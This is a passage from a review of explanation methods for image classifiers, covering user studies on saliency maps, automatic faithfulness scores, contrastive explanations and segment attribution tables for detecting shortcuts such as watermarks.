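| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Occlusion maps raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on huskies and wolves and by 7 on leaves. The control maps gave little or no benefit, so the gains did not come merely from having something highlighted. This is stronger evidence than the original husky-and-wolf test, because separate groups saw the photos with and without maps. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, so their results support it only by analogy with occlusion.

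None of the six methods tested helped with the ImageNet errors. People did about as well with plain gradients as with no map, and slightly worse with the others, though the groups were so small that the drop may be due to chance.

Even an accurate map can lead to a wrong prediction, as the husky photo shows. Suppose a user has to guess which of two altered versions has the higher husky score:

- **Face hidden or snow hidden:** the photo scores 0.80 without the face and 0.70 without the snow. The occlusion map gives the right answer because it ranks the snow above the face. LIME with equal sample weights gives the wrong one.
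- **Only the dog or only the snow:** the dog alone scores 0.70 and the snow alone 0.20. LIME gives the right answer. The occlusion map suggests the snow, because its effect of 0.20 is larger than the face and body effects combined.

The choice of question in a study could therefore favour either method, just as the task used by Shitole and colleagues suited their structured attention graphs.

### Deciding whether a prediction is right

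People who use a classifier often need to decide whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, studied this decision with 320 lay users. Each user saw 40 photos with a ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, and said whether each label was correct. Ten of the photos were used to check that users were following the instructions, and the results come from the other 30. About half of the users saw general ImageNet photos, and the others saw photos of 120 dog breeds.

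Some users got no further help. Others saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, the mask search by Fong and colleagues. A control group saw maps from a program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photos of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the test photo.

| Help besides the label and confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Dog breed accuracy |
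|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Noticeable object (control) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar photos gave the best results, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, users shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photos did significantly worse than users with no help. The researchers had chosen the photos so that two-thirds of the labels were wrong, many because of tiny changes designed to fool the network. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 67%, so users were accepting too many wrong dog labels.

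Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary photos, with correct and incorrect labels in their usual proportions. For ImageNet, a rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. Users who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. But the maps of noticeable objects, which contained no information about the classifier, also helped, so much of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than explaining the prediction. For dog breeds, the confidence rule scored 81.1%, and users scored lower with or without heat maps.

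Eleven AI experts also found the similar photos significantly more useful than Grad-CAM. Müller and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chu and colleagues (2020) in which maps did not help people classify images better either, even when the maps selected highly relevant areas.

### Why maps help with some tasks

An importance map shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to work out what it is. This is easy when the bright area contains snow in photo after photo. It is much harder when the bright area covers an object that should matter anyway, because the classifier might be responding to the object's colour, texture or shape. Errors on ImageNet can also have many causes, so there may be no single rule for people to learn.

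People also do better with explanations when the objects are familiar. In the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, 35% of the volunteers named the bias with LIME when it involved people, but only 6% did when it involved cushions or grids. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that lay users know too little about dog breeds to judge the labels, while ImageNet includes many everyday objects. A map cannot supply that knowledge, since it may show that the network looked at the ears but not whether they belong to a husky or a malamute.

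People may find real biases harder to detect than these studies suggest. Ribeiro et al. and Rodrigues et al. trained their classifiers to have one strong bias and chose photos that would reveal it. Someone checking an ordinary classifier doesn't know whether there is a bias to find, and any bias may affect only a few photos. Most participants were students, crowd workers or other volunteers looking at everyday scenes, so the results may not apply to doctors reading scans.

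### Automatic scores and human performance

Automatic scores have so far been poor at predicting which explanations help people. Better scores would reduce the need for user studies. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they tried predicted when maps would be useful. Measures of how complex a map was, or how hard it was to tell which feature it highlighted, better predicted when maps would fail to help.

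Nguyen and colleagues tested the pointing game and two measures of how well a map overlaps a labelled object. All three correlated poorly with the accuracy of users' decisions. A map can locate the object perfectly without showing whether the label is right, which may explain the poor correlation. Müller and colleagues review a study by Lu and colleagues (2021), which found that people classified images more accurately from connected regions than from scattered pixels, and that automated measures of fidelity did not match these results.

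Each study compared only a few explanation methods, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship between faithfulness and usefulness. But even a good measure of faithfulness might not predict usefulness, because a faithful map can be too speckled to read.

### Which question the map answers

A map may also fail to help because it explains something other than what the user wants to know. For example, it may show why the classifier chose "husky" when the user wants to know why the dog is not a malamute. The 2025 taxonomy by Elisha and colleagues sorts such questions by whether they concern one answer or a comparison, and whether they concern a single class or a group.

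Occlusion and LIME can address all of these questions if the user changes the score they explain. One way to do so is:

| Question | Score to explain |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | Husky probability |
| Why husky and not malamute? | Husky probability minus malamute probability |
| Why husky and not another dog? | Husky probability minus the average for other breeds |
| Why dog? | Sum of the probabilities of all dog breeds |
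| Why dog and not cat? | Sum for dog breeds minus sum for cat breeds |

Elisha and colleagues propose four automatic measures for explanations that answer questions other than why a classifier chose a class such as "husky". To test explanations of why it favored one class over another, they hide the pixels that a map presents as evidence for the first class over the second, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and average the second class's lead over the first. They tested ten methods on four networks and three photo collections, but did not include occlusion, LIME or RISE. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the four researchers had helped to develop, performed best.

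They also conclude from higher scores on the group measures that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The measures' formulas differ too much for that comparison to be reliable. For example, one measure uses the gap between two probabilities, while others average changes over every class in a group.

Xie, Li and colleagues designed a user test of comparative heat maps in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*. Participants see two heat maps of the same photo and match them to two easily confused classes, such as cello and violin. During training, they guess and then see the answer; afterward, they match maps for new photos without feedback. The researchers instruct them to use what they have learned about the model, because someone who knows the instruments well might otherwise match the maps without learning anything about the model.

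In an automatic comparison on 10,000 ImageNet photos, Xie and colleagues found that LIME was the weakest of four methods for making explanation maps. On one measure of how well the maps separated similar classes, LIME scored 0.049 for a ResNet50, compared with 0.080 for Grad-CAM and 0.090 for RISE. Elisha and colleagues criticise this measure because it relies on an unstable cutoff and multiplies probabilities in a way that makes the result hard to interpret.

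### Summarising many maps in a table

Questions about a classifier's general behaviour require many maps, and people can't reliably compare hundreds of them by eye. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, propose Segment Attribution Tables to summarise them:

1. Compute an importance map for each photo.
2. Use a segmentation model to find named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark".
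3. Average the importance scores inside each part, ignore the sign of the result, and rank the parts.
4. Combine the results for each name across all the photos.

Naming the parts lets the table group watermarks even when they are in different corners. A method that groups maps by the position of their bright areas could treat those watermarks as separate patterns.

The averages in the table depend on how it treats parts that are missing from some photos. Suppose snow appears in two of ten husky photos, with an average importance of 0.20 in each. Averaging over those two photos gives 0.20, while counting the other eight as zero gives 0.04. The first figure measures snow's importance when it is present, and the second measures its importance across the collection. Hinns and Martens report both kinds of average because the second can hide a rare shortcut.

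They tested the tables on classifiers that separate horses from zebras, adding watermarks to different proportions of the zebra training photos. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once it was on about 15% of those photos. By contrast, even when 25% had the watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test photos with and without it. When every zebra training photo had a watermark, the difference reached 50 points, because the classifier called every photo without a watermark a horse.

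The maps came from a version of LRP, one of the methods that Clark and colleagues found to highlight visible watermarks regardless of how the network was trained. A high rank for "watermark" in a single table is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The comparison between classifiers is more convincing, because they were tested on the same photos and the watermark ranked higher as more of the training photos contained it.

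Hinns and Martens also trained two classifiers to recognise actions such as climbing, diving and fishing, one of them on less biased photos. That classifier gave more importance to the person and generally less to the rock or water. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables for these three actions, so the less biased photos did not remove the reliance on the background.

The tables also work with LIME maps, although Hinns and Martens did not test that combination. Averaging would reduce LIME's sampling noise but not a bias that affects every map, such as one caused by a fill that makes snow look unimportant. The segmentation model must also find and name the right part. In the zebra test, Hinns and Martens added "watermark" to the list of parts themselves. A user who didn't already suspect a watermark might not think to add it.
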